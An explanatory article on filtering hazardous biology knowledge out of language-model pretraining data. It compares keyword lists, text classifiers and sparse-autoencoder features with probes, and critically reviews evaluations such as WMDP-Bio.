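# Filtering hazardous knowledge out of pretraining data with keywords, classifiers and internal features

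## What pretraining filters are for and how they are judged

Pretraining data filtering means removing selected text from the corpus on which a developer first trains a language model. Developers have long filtered web text to remove duplicates, spam and abuse. A narrower use is to remove text about one dangerous subject, such as the biology behind biological weapons, in the hope that the model will not learn that subject but will still learn everything else.

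A developer can find hazardous text with a keyword list, flagging any document that contains enough of the listed terms. Another option is a text classifier, a small model trained on labelled examples to score how likely a document is to belong to the hazardous subject. The newest filters use internal activations, the numbers an existing language model computes as it processes a text. Researchers use a sparse autoencoder to convert those numbers into a few active features out of many thousands, then select the features that respond to the subject.

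### How a model comes to know a subject

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token from the ones before it. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numerical strengths of its internal connections, to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this stage takes weeks or months, uses billions or trillions of examples, and produces a "base model". The model picks up facts that help it make these predictions. For example, it learns virology because that helps it predict the next word of a virology paper, and if the corpus contains no virology, training doesn't push the model to learn it.

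Loss measures how well a model predicts text. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next; for a text, it is the average over all the tokens. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6, so lower is better. Knowing medicine makes it easier to guess the next word of a medical article, so a model's loss on medical articles is a rough measure of its medical knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, rely on this measure for their smaller models, which are too weak to give a useful signal on exam questions. It is only a rough measure because loss also depends on vocabulary and style. One version of their filter also acts on the loss directly, so they tested their largest models on multiple-choice and free-response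 questions too.

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a much smaller dataset. A developer who wants a model to turn down dangerous requests fine-tunes it on examples in which the right reply is a refusal. This shifts the weights enough to change the reply, but it doesn't require the model to lose the facts. Rathi and Radford write that pretraining gives a model its capabilities more or less indiscriminately, and later training brings them out in a form people can use. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar account by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning usually lays a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that remain underneath and that a little more fine-tuning can revive. The paper also reports that attackers could consistently undo earlier safeguards, including ones meant to resist tampering, within several hundred fine-tuning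 steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. Those safeguards include unlearning, which trains a finished model further so that it loses or cannot use chosen knowledge.

How much pretraining filters matter depends on who holds the weights. A company that keeps them on its own servers can screen prompts and answers, and it can change the screens when someone gets past them. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it without the screens and fine-tune away its refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copies. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a plain-language summary by the research group that led the study, warns that people can also break such safeguards by accident while fine-tuning for an innocent purpose. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), open-weight models might continue to spread frontier models'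 dual-use capabilities, which have both good and harmful uses, only a few months after the frontier models come out.

Users can put the filtered knowledge back by fine-tuning the model, as Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) noted in *The WMDP Benchmark*. EleutherAI accepts this. It hopes that filtering will make this too difficult for people who have little data, but it does not expect a filtered model to withstand unlimited fine-tuning on good data. Researchers therefore measure tamper resistance, the effort it takes to undo a safeguard by altering the model, in fine-tuning steps or tokens.

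### Scoring the filter

Studies of filtering divide knowledge into a forget domain, which the model should not learn, and a retain domain, which covers everything it should still learn. The ideal model does almost as well as an unfiltered one on the retain domain and as badly as possible on the forget domain. A developer could easily meet either goal alone by deleting nothing or deleting everything. Meeting both is difficult where the domains overlap, because the same paper may help both a vaccine developer and an attacker.

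Precision, recall and F1 measure how well a filter finds its target. Suppose 50 of 1,000 documents belong to the forget domain, and a filter flags 80 documents, 40 of them correctly. Precision is the share of flagged text that belongs to the target, here 40 out of 80, or 0.5. Recall is the share of target text that the filter caught, here 40 out of 50, or 0.8. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 + 0.8), or about 0.62. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower number when the two are far apart, so a filter cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything. Accuracy would not be useful here, because the filter sorts 950 of the 1,000 documents correctly, the same number as a filter that flags nothing.

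Precision depends on how rare the target is. The same filter wrongly flags about 4% of the harmless documents. With those same error rates, its precision rises to about 0.95 on a test set of 500 target documents and 500 harmless ones. Precision measured on a balanced test set can therefore overstate a filter's precision on web text, where the target is scarce.

Developers must also choose which error to prefer. A classifier gives each piece of text a score, and the developer removes text that scores above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold removes more of the target text, but usually more harmless text too. Rathi and Radford mostly used the threshold that gave the highest F1, which weights precision and recall equally. O'Brien and colleagues chose to over-filter to miss as little as possible.

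None of these numbers measures what a model will know after training. A filter with high recall may still let through enough text to teach the subject, and one with poor precision may do no visible harm if the harmless text it removed was redundant. To find out, researchers have to train at least two models from scratch, differing only in their training data, and test both.

### Stand-ins for dangerous knowledge

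Those tests seldom measure the dangerous subject itself. One reason, given by Li and colleagues, is that a public dataset of truly sensitive questions would help the people it was meant to stop. Governments and AI companies have private tests, but outsiders cannot use them to check a result or compare two methods. A proxy, which is a harmless subject or test that stands in for the dangerous one, avoids both problems. EleutherAI says its proxy let it be fairly open about its data and results. Another reason is that the models academic researchers can afford to train many times are too small to show dangerous capabilities even without a filter, so testing for those capabilities could not reveal the filter's effect.

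The usual proxy for biothreat knowledge is WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which Li and colleagues built for more than $200,000. Academics and technical consultants wrote its four-choice questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge, and the team removed anything its experts considered sensitive. The first version had 1,520 biology questions. The version now in use has 1,273, according to *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning.

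Li and colleagues checked whether the public questions are a good proxy for hazardous knowledge by using 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. They gave these to two open-weight models before and after unlearning, and both times accuracy was close to that on the public questions. This is fair evidence, but it comes from only two models and one unlearning method. The private questions were also written using the same process as the public ones, so they presumably share any flaws in how those were constructed.

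A model can answer some WMDP-Bio questions without the knowledge they are meant to test. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, where chance is 25%. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) had earlier reported 42%, and also found that "all of the above" options are correct most of the time. In that study, a small Google model answered 172 questions correctly whatever the order of the options. It still answered 39 of them correctly when the researchers removed the question and showed only the options.

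This matters a good deal for judging filters. A model that knows no relevant biology but has a knack for exams could score in the forties, and a reader would conclude that the filter leaks. O'Brien and colleagues answered with two cleaned subsets:

- **Robust multiple choice, 868 questions.** They showed three language models the answer options without the questions. The models scored between 50% and 55%. All three were right on 405 questions, and the researchers removed those. Three independent blind guessers would all be right on only about 20 of the 1,273.
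- **Verified cloze, 1,076 questions.** Here the model never sees the options side by side. The researchers compute how probable the model finds each answer as a continuation of the question, correct for the answer's length, and count the most probable one as its choice. They dropped 197 questions that make no sense without the full list of options.

The unfiltered model scored 73% on the 405 guessable questions and 43% on the other 868, the robust subset. A model trained without any of the documents flagged by a keyword list still scored 49% on the guessable questions but only 35% on the rest, so much of the biology knowledge it seemed to retain was test-taking skill. Some questions in the robust subset can probably still be guessed, since those that only two of the three models could guess were kept.

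*SHRED* (2026), another unlearning paper, raises the separate problem that a substantial fraction of WMDP questions depends on knowledge outside the collection of papers supplied with the benchmark to represent the forget domain. Many researchers assume that a model without those papers would fail the test. For 93% of the biology questions, some longer word from the correct answer appears in the collection, but many of these matches are coincidental. The collection therefore reflects what the test covers only imperfectly, which is a problem for anyone who uses it to define what a filter should catch, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

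Rathi and Radford used medicine as their forget domain instead of WMDP-Bio. Their models, which range from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, are too small to show real dangerous capabilities, but a 1.8-billion-parameter model can learn some medicine if its corpus contains enough of it. Medicine also has existing material for evaluation, with research articles for measuring loss and licensing and entrance exams for multiple-choice questions. They chose biology as the closest subject to retain and tracked it separately from more distant material such as physics and philosophy papers. This makes the test demanding because medicine and biology share vocabulary, authors and often paragraphs, so an imprecise filter will damage biology long before it harms anything else. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also chose medicine as the subject to suppress in *DETER*, a study of suppressing knowledge during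 pretraining.

Medicine is an imperfect stand-in for biothreats because it is a vast subject found all over the web, while the knowledge that worries biosecurity experts is narrow and rare. A filter for a narrow subject has less text to find and can keep more of the related text, but each document it misses may matter more. Results on medicine could therefore overstate or understate how well filtering would work on biothreats.

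### From test scores to harm

No proxy shows whether a real person could do more harm with the model. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but that a model with a high score is not necessarily unsafe, since it may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. They also warn that a low score on this one benchmark can give a false sense of safety. Multiple-choice questions don't test whether a model would give useful help when someone needed it.

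Experiments with novices show how much results on computer-based tasks can differ from results in a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to language models answered over 17% of computer-based biology tasks correctly, against about 5% for novices with only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in a physical laboratory. Access to models did not raise the share of novices who completed the main sequence of tasks, although it did help with one of them, cell culture. So few people in either group finished the sequence that the trial could easily have missed a real effect.

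Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the mid-2025 models had often given wrong advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only thing that had held the novices back. The accuracy of such advice had risen by 2026, so the laboratory result does not establish a lasting limit. Neither trial compared a filtered model with an unfiltered one. The claim that a lower WMDP-Bio score means fewer people able to do harm therefore rests on argument, and no experiment has yet tested it.

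## Keyword lists and text classifiers

Searching documents for words on a list takes the least compute of any way to filter a corpus, because it doesn't require running a neural network. But a news story about an epidemic may contain the same words as a virology paper. A text classifier can often tell the two apart, but it takes more compute to run on hundreds of millions of documents. O'Brien and colleagues combined the two methods, using a keyword list for most of the sorting and a classifier to review the documents the list flagged.

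### How the two-stage filter works

Both stages start from the papers supplied with WMDP-Bio, 24,453 on the forget domain and 66,360 on general biology. To make the keyword list, O'Brien and colleagues gave 15,231 of the forget papers to Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta, and asked it for scientific terms that seldom appear in ordinary text. The model then checked whether each term, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk. The researchers dropped terms that were too common in general biology and kept only those with at least 40% of their occurrences in forget papers, which left 6,178 terms.

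The keyword list flags any document that contains two or more of its terms. In the pretraining corpus, 91.58% of documents are not flagged and get no further check.

The second stage is a fine-tuned version of ModernBERT-Large, a small language model better suited to classifying text than generating it. Its training set had 198,184 documents, about a third of them from the forget domain. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B label about 75,000 web documents that the keyword list had flagged. They also had a smaller Llama model rewrite scientific papers as lectures, news articles and exams, because a classifier trained only on papers could miss the same knowledge in those forms on the web. They added papers on subjects such as physics, law and cybersecurity as harmless examples.

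The classifier splits a long document into chunks, and the filter removes the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold. The researchers chose to over-filter, setting the threshold at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the scores were accurate probabilities, the filter would remove even documents that were almost 99% likely to be harmless.

Using both stages throughout training added 0.83% to the computation needed to train one model. About half of that was used to generate the rewritten papers, and running the classifier on the flagged documents took about 0.25%. The total excludes the keyword search, which runs on ordinary processors and needs very little computation.

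Filtering's share is larger when measured in hardware time, probably because a small classifier leaves much of a graphics processor idle. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 graphics processors, or 2,880 processor-hours, which is about 18% of the roughly 15,600 used to train a model. Still, a developer has to filter a corpus only once, however many models it then trains. The compute needed for filtering also depends only on the amount of text, while training compute grows with the size of the model too, so for a model ten times larger the 0.83% would shrink to about 0.08%.

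### The "strong" and "weak" filters

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters in two phases. The first used 500 billion tokens of English web text for each model, about 410 million documents. The second phase, annealing, added 50 billion tokens, half of them new web text and the rest mostly academic papers, encyclopedia articles, and questions with answers. The researchers included extra science in this phase so that the unfiltered model would learn enough for filtering to make a visible difference. They trained only until that model reached 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test, and used the rest of their budget for filtered versions.

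The strong filter uses only the keyword list in both phases and deletes every document it flags, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The weak filter is identical in pretraining, but in annealing the classifier reviews the flagged documents. It cleared nearly half of them, so the weak filter removed 4.96% of the annealing documents.

A model trained on fewer tokens might score worse for that reason alone, so the researchers repeated a small part of each filtered corpus to train every model on 550 billion tokens. For the weak filter, they also replaced the removed annealing documents with ones that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, to keep the share of scientific text about the same.

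This was a sensible choice, but it means the strong and weak models differ in both the training data removed and the data that replaced it, so a difference between their scores doesn't isolate the effect of the classifier.

### Closed-book scores

In a closed-book test, the model has to answer from what it learned in training, with no reference text in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each filter. Random guessing scores 25% on the two WMDP-Bio subsets and on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The last column averages MMLU with PIQA, LAMBADA and HellaSwag, three tests of common sense and reading.

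| Filter | WMDP-Bio, robust multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, verified cloze | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strong (keywords in both phases) | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak (keywords, then keywords and classifier) | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Keywords and classifier in both phases | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |
| Keywords and classifier, then keywords | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 56.2 |
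| "Extra weak" (keywords and a classifier with a 0.5 threshold) | 38.0 | 29.4 | 44.1 | 55.8 |

Filtering clearly worked on the proxy. On the cloze questions, where the model never sees the options side by side, the strong filter brought the score down to chance, and all the other filters except the extra weak one came close. Multiple-choice scores stayed well above chance. Some of that gap is probably due to the model guessing from the options, which the robust subset reduces but doesn't rule out, so the cloze result is better evidence that the knowledge is missing.

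The best filter is much harder to identify. With 868 multiple-choice questions, a score near 35% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the cloze scores have a standard error of about 1.3. Most differences among the first four filters are smaller than these errors or not much larger, and each row comes from a single training run. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that keywords alone gave the lowest WMDP-Bio performance, which is true of the average of the two tests, but only by half a point.

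The researchers also tested whether the scores were low because the filter had removed so many exam-style documents that the model no longer knew how to handle multiple-choice questions. They trained an unfiltered and a weakly filtered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents about other subjects, which they had first screened with the keyword list. Both models gained about two points on the robust subset and the gap between them stayed at about ten, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the difference.

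The general scores look reassuring, but they don't show that filtering improves a model. The weak filter raised the four-test average by 1.8 points, and nearly all of that came from LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. LAMBADA scores varied widely in this project for reasons unrelated to hazardous biology. According to EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* model card, the unfiltered model scored 63% on it before annealing and 47% afterwards.

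The strong filter's 1.7-point loss on MMLU is also uncertain. The same model card gives MMLU scores at the end of the first phase, when the model filtered by keywords alone scored 43.5%, the unfiltered model 42.8%, and the model with the milder two-stage filter 41.0%. A filter that removes less text shouldn't do more damage, so these differences probably reflect random variation between training runs. If that variation can reach two points, it could also explain the strong filter's loss.

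A biothreat filter is likely to do most of its unintended damage to a model's knowledge of harmless biology. O'Brien and colleagues measured this damage with MMLU's high-school and college biology questions. They published the results only as a bar chart without numbers, and describe the effects on general capabilities as minor. Their explicit claim of "no apparent net degradation" covers non-biology capabilities. The two biology subjects contain only a few hundred questions between them, which is too few to detect a small loss. The researchers also excluded virology and medical genetics from this measure because those subjects overlap with WMDP-Bio. Excluding them is reasonable for a clean experiment, but a medical student would be most likely to notice the filter in those subjects.

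### Anthropic's comparison of classifiers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to remove a wider range of knowledge, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared several ways to find the text to remove, then pretrained models on the rest.

String matching took the least compute of the methods. The researchers compiled a list of names that call for extra caution and scored each document by how densely the names appear in it. Density treats long and short documents more evenly than the other study's two-term rule, which gives a long document more chances to trigger the filter. But a short dangerous passage in a long, otherwise harmless document may not raise the density much.

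FastText, the next least compute-intensive method, is a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples which words and pairs of adjacent words tend to appear in harmful text. It can run very fast because it ignores word order beyond those pairs.

The other methods use language models. For the fine-tuned classifier, the researchers trained a model much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku on labelled harmful and harmless text. This classifier takes orders of magnitude more compute to run than FastText. For the prompted classifier, instead of training a model, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is far larger, a "constitution" (a written set of rules about what counts as harmful) and asked it to flag documents that broke the rules. They also tried a second constitution that focused on a different aspect of the subject.

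Holdout loss, which Chen and colleagues took from work by Mindermann and colleagues in 2022, doesn't ask a model for a verdict at all. It compares how well two models predict the same document. One is an ordinary model. The other is a "canary" model that has specialised in the forget domain, either through fine-tuning on harmful documents or because its prompt contains some as examples. The score is a subtraction:

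score = loss of the ordinary model − loss of the canary model

Suppose the ordinary model has a loss of 2.4 on a document and the canary has a loss of 1.8. The score is the difference, 0.6, which suggests that the text resembles what the canary trained on. On a bread recipe both models might have a loss of 2.1, which gives a score of zero. The subtraction is necessary because some text, such as standard legal wording, is easy for any model to predict and would have a low loss under both. The method takes a lot of compute, since Chen and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for it and each document needs a loss from both models.

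Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents for comparing the methods, so they made some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless ones by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. A version of the same model without the usual training to refuse wrote the harmful ones by answering WMDP questions. The prompted classifier had the highest F1 on this test set, at 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned classifier at 0.94. FastText and holdout loss scored lower. The researchers didn't score string matching, because they had designed it to catch only some kinds of harm.

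### Why the best scorer made a worse filter

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on a whole pretraining corpus, so Chen and colleagues used the small fine-tuned classifier for the full scan. They tested whether it improved with the string-matching list added, so that either method could flag a document, or with the prompted classifier added as a second step.

Chen and colleagues then pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered text and one on filtered text. They started from a larger pool of text so that both models in a pair were trained on the same number of examples, whereas O'Brien and colleagues had trained their models on part of the corpus more than once.

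Adding the list of names made no consistent difference, perhaps because the fine-tuned classifier already caught the documents that contained them. Adding the prompted classifier made the filter worse. The fine-tuned classifier alone lowered the model's score on the hazardous questions, but with both classifiers the score was slightly higher than with no filter.

If the second step reviewed only the documents that the first had flagged, like the classifier stage in the other study, its mistakes could explain part of this result. Each time the prompted classifier wrongly cleared a harmful document, that document went back into the corpus, and enough of these mistakes would cancel the benefit of filtering. They wouldn't push the score above that of an unfiltered model, but the reported rise was slight and may be noise.

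It is less obvious why the classifier with the highest F1 made so many mistakes. Chen and colleagues suggest that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones in the test, which seems likely. Versions of one model wrote all the test documents as answers to exam questions, and the prompted classifier was that model too. A neat answer to a question about weapons is easier to recognise than a scanned report, a forum thread or a badly formatted patent, and the test contained nothing like those. Chen and colleagues also suggest that harm is too subtle to define in a prompt, and that a classifier learns it better from labelled examples.

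Either way, a two-point difference in F1 on synthetic text didn't help predict which filter would work in pretraining, which is a reason to be cautious about F1 scores for filters. Chen and colleagues also read samples of the flagged text and found that the samples matched what they wanted to remove. This checks precision but can't show what the filter missed.

### The 33% figure

The fine-tuned classifier alone became the final filter, and Chen and colleagues report that it reduced performance on hazardous questions by 33%. The accuracy of their medium-sized model fell from 33.7% to 30.8% on multiple-choice questions from WMDP. The percentage comes from counting only the part of the score above chance. A model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of four-choice questions right, so the unfiltered model had 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points to lose. It lost 33.7 − 30.8 = 2.9 of them:

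(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

This is a fair way to report the result, because no filter can be expected to push accuracy below chance, but it makes a small change sound large. The filtered model got about three more questions wrong per hundred than the unfiltered one. If each model guessed at random whenever it hadn't learned the answer, the unfiltered model had learned about 12% of the answers and the filtered one about 8%.

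The starting score of 33.7% was very low. Always picking the longest answer does better on the biology part of WMDP. Results from a model that knows so little can't show how well the filter would work on one that knows a lot, and some of the 8.7 points may reflect test-taking skill that no filter would remove. Dividing by only 8.7 points also makes the percentage reduction unstable. Chen and colleagues give each accuracy a margin of ±0.4 points. If those are independent standard errors, the reduction could easily be anywhere from 28% to 39%. They also report this figure for one of several thresholds they tried, and using the same tests to help choose the threshold and to measure the reduction tends to exaggerate it.

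At that threshold they found no significant drop in performance on prose, code, mathematics, MMLU as a whole, or its chemistry and biology questions. When they filtered more aggressively, performance on chemistry and biology fell most. The mathematics results were noisy, better than the unfiltered model's at some thresholds and worse at others.

The same formula allows a rough comparison with the other study. On the full WMDP-Bio test, O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored 52.8%, their strongly filtered model 39.9% and their weakly filtered model 41.2%, so the formula gives reductions of 46% and 42%. On the cloze questions, the reductions were just over 100% and 84%. These figures don't show that a keyword list beats a fine-tuned classifier, because the two teams filtered different corpora for different subjects. O'Brien and colleagues had also deliberately added science to the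 last phase of training, which gave their filter more to remove.

### Cost, missed text and wrongly removed text

Keyword matching takes far less compute than a classifier, and it can also reduce the number of documents a classifier has to process. In the two-stage filter, the keyword list removed the need to classify more than 90% of the corpus. Scaling up the reported figures suggests that running the same classifier on every pretraining document would have taken about 2.6% of training compute instead of about 0.2%. Either amount is feasible for a company, so compute is mainly an argument against very large classifiers such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

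The saving comes at the expense of recall. The keyword list sets the upper limit, because a classifier that reviews only flagged documents can't catch what the list missed. O'Brien and colleagues measured the list's recall at 98%, but they tested it on papers from the same collection as those that supplied the keywords. Recall stayed at 98% when they added web documents to the test, which proves little because they took those documents from the ones the list had already flagged. Nobody has measured how much relevant web text the list misses. The researchers infer from the near-chance WMDP-Bio scores that it can't be much. That is reasonable for the knowledge the benchmark covers, but the scores don't measure knowledge the benchmark leaves out.

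*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how text about AI affects the behaviour of models trained on it, has a similar gap in its evidence. The study used a handwritten keyword list to find text that portrays intelligent machines in conflict with people. The list was meant to catch all 230 labelled examples while removing less than 10% of the training data. Because those examples guided the list's design, perfect recall on them wouldn't guarantee perfect recall on other text.

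The clearest weakness of keyword lists is that they remove many harmless documents. The list in the two-stage filter had a precision of 58% on the scientific papers and their rewritten versions, and 44% when the test also included web documents. Its precision on ordinary web text is probably lower, because over a third of the documents in those tests belonged to the forget domain, a far higher share than on the web. The 75,000 flagged web documents that Llama labelled give a better estimate. Llama put only about 8,500 of them (11%) in the forget domain, even though it was instructed to include borderline cases. If that sample is typical, almost nine out of ten web documents that the strong filter deleted were harmless.

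A stricter classifier avoids most of this waste. The extra weak filter, which required a score of 0.5, removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents and 2.02% of annealing documents. By the scores in EleutherAI's model card, it still achieved about 65% of the strong filter's reduction on the multiple-choice questions and 59% on the cloze questions. So a small set of obvious documents supplies more than half of the knowledge, and the rest seems to be spread thinly over much more text that a strict classifier leaves in. To make a model score at chance, a developer has to remove much of that text too, including many documents that look harmless.

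Classifiers make odd mistakes too when the threshold is low. O'Brien and colleagues published random samples of the annealing data that their weak filter removed after both stages. The samples include a news story about oil prices during the COVID-19 pandemic, an encyclopedia article about a cancelled basketball tournament, a programmer's question about making compiled software harder to reverse-engineer, and English sentences with French translations. The classifier was trained only on English, which may explain the last mistake.

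These mistakes did so little visible damage that O'Brien and colleagues now see removing too little as a more common concern than removing too much, according to their plain-language summary. Their results support this view for general ability, probably because a web corpus is so repetitive that losing a tenth of it hardly matters. The support is weaker for specialist knowledge close to the forget domain, which has fewer copies in the corpus and which they tested least.

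The choice between the two methods also depends on the subject. *Position* (2026), a paper about how censors could use alignment methods, argues that keyword filters are better suited to removing specific facts or events, while model-based filters can also remove abstract concepts and viewpoints. A keyword list can use virology's technical vocabulary, but conflict between people and machines has no such vocabulary, and the hand-written list in *Alignment Pretraining* mostly caught documents about science, software, ecology, and military or government matters.

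All of these filters keep or delete whole documents. Rathi and Radford point out that unwanted text often appears in otherwise harmless documents, so even a filter that flags the right documents will delete harmless text too.

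## Labelling text with a model's internal features

To remove only the medical parts of a document, a developer needs to know which of its tokens are medical. Documents sorted by subject are easy to find or generate, but labels for individual tokens are much scarcer. Rathi and Radford made their own token labels from the internal activations of an existing language model that had been trained on plenty of medical text.

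### Activations, linear probes and sparse autoencoders

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers that each change it. The numbers at a given layer are called the token's activations. Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, has 3,584 activations per token at each layer. The layers also mix in information from the preceding text, so the word "virus" produces different activations in a nursing manual than in a guide to computer security.

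A linear probe is the simplest way to classify text by its activations. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is the constant, and p is the probability that the token belongs to the subject. Researchers fit w and b to labelled examples and leave the language model unchanged. A probe is fast to fit and run, but fitting it requires labels.

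A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns without labels. Its first half, the encoder, turns activations into features:

h = ReLU(Wx + b)

- **x** is the list of activations for one token.
- **W** is a table of weights, with one row for each feature.
- **b** is a list of constants, one for each feature.
- **ReLU** replaces every negative number with zero and leaves positive numbers alone.
- **h** is the resulting list, which gives the strength of each feature on that token.

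Suppose x has only two numbers, 3 and 1. A feature with weights 0.5 and −1 and a constant of −0.2 fires with a strength of 0.5 × 3 − 1 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.3. Another feature, with weights −1 and 1 and a constant of zero, gets −2, which ReLU turns into zero, so it doesn't fire.

The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original activations from h. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual training loss:

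L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the squared difference between the original activations x and the rebuilt ones x̂, which trains the SAE to keep information. The second is the sum of all the feature strengths multiplied by λ, a number the researchers choose. It trains the SAE to use as few features as possible, so most entries in h end up at zero.

Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because single activations are hard to interpret, since the same activation may be high for several unrelated topics. An SAE has many more features than there are activations, so more topics can have their own feature. Some SAEs enforce sparsity directly. Those in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which Alibaba's Qwen team trained on its own models, keep only the 50 or 100 strongest features for each token.

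Each row of W does much the same arithmetic as a linear probe, but a probe's weights are trained to separate medical from non-medical tokens, while an SAE learns its rows by reconstructing activations. Someone then has to work out what each SAE feature responds to.

### From 600 features to labelled tokens

Rathi and Radford first defined what counts as medical, mostly following the topics in the exams they used to test the models. Their definition includes symptoms and treatments, medical devices, human physiology, virology and medical genetics, but excludes public health, psychiatry, pregnancy and non-medical biochemistry.

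They took their features from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. They chose an SAE with about 16,000 features that takes its input from layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Later layers tended to have better features for this task. The researchers suspect this is because the model separates medicine from biology more clearly there.

Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a short description of each feature, and Claude Sonnet 4 used the description to classify the feature as medical or non-medical. The researchers scored how well each description matched the text that activates its feature, and discarded features whose descriptions scored below 0.9. This left 600 features, fewer than 4% of the total.

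A token counts as medical if at least two of the 600 features have activations on it at least four standard deviations above their averages. For example, a feature with an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has to reach 2.1.

A single active feature would be weak evidence that a word is medical, because the descriptions vary in quality and the features vary in breadth. One description in the SAE is "references to health and medical information", and another is about research data on a single drug, Galafold. A broad health feature may activate on a biochemistry term that is outside the definition of medicine. SAEs also tend to split a subject into several overlapping features, so a clearly medical word will often activate more than one.

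This rule alone would pick out isolated technical words. In Rathi and Radford's example, "insert the catheter", "catheter" is a medical word, but "insert" and "the" appear in every kind of text and are unlikely to make two medical features fire strongly. Removing only "catheter" would leave a fragment of a medical instruction in the corpus.

The researchers therefore also labelled a token as medical if it was next to a medical token and at least one of the 600 features was active on it, however weakly. In the example, the label can pass from "catheter" to "the", and then from "the" to "insert". The researchers repeated this step until no more labels changed. The labels stop at the first token with no active medical feature, which keeps them from spreading through the whole document.

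Gemma processes text from left to right, so its activations at "insert" can't reflect the later word "catheter". A medical feature will be active on "insert" only if earlier text, such as a sentence about a patient, has established a medical context. The label may therefore fail to spread to the opening words of a medical passage.

Rathi and Radford chose the cut-offs mostly by inspecting the results, and they describe the labels as systematically noisy. They wanted labels good enough to train another classifier, which might learn the general pattern without reproducing every mistake.

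### Why a smaller model does the filtering

Rathi and Radford used the features to label only a sample of text, mainly because running Gemma 2 9B on a whole corpus takes too much compute. As a rule of thumb, running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training one takes about six. By that estimate, running Gemma on a corpus takes about 1.7 times as much compute as training their largest model, which has 1.8 billion parameters, on the same text. Running Gemma only up to layer 31 would still take more compute than the training.

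Accuracy is another reason. Rathi and Radford cite two 2025 studies in which SAEs did worse than simple linear probes at classification. That fits with how they are trained. A probe can use anything in the activations that helps to separate the classes, while an SAE discards some information and isn't trained to separate the classes a particular developer chooses. SAEs are more useful for finding a concept when no labels exist.

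The researchers therefore used the SAE to make labels and trained a probe on them. They collected 128,000 documents, about three-quarters of them academic papers and the rest educational web pages, and trained the probe on 8.2 million tokens, half medical and half not. The models they planned to pretrain divide text into tokens differently from Gemma, so the researchers had to transfer the labels to the new tokens. They labelled a new token medical even if a medical Gemma token covered only part of it.

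The probe uses the activations of two small language models, one that processes text from left to right and one from right to left. The researchers joined the two models' activations for each token and fitted a single probe to the result. At the word "insert", the right-to-left model has already processed "catheter", so the probe has context that Gemma lacked.

The finished filter uses internal activations from these two small models, but no longer uses the SAE features once the probe is trained. The method therefore combines two approaches, using features to label text and a trained classifier to filter it. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier also computes internal activations, as any neural network does, but they fine-tuned the whole network. Rathi and Radford kept their models fixed and trained only a probe, because a simple probe is less likely to pick up accidental patterns in noisy labels.

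The table shows the probe's F1 when it uses internal features from different models. The validation set has the same mix of papers and web pages as the training data, and the test set has only web pages.

| Model that supplies the activations | F1, validation | F1, test |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large, 395 million parameters | 0.794 | 0.812 |
| A 65-million-parameter model trained on educational web text | 0.808 | 0.834 |
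| Two-directional pair, 61 million parameters each | 0.830 | 0.880 |
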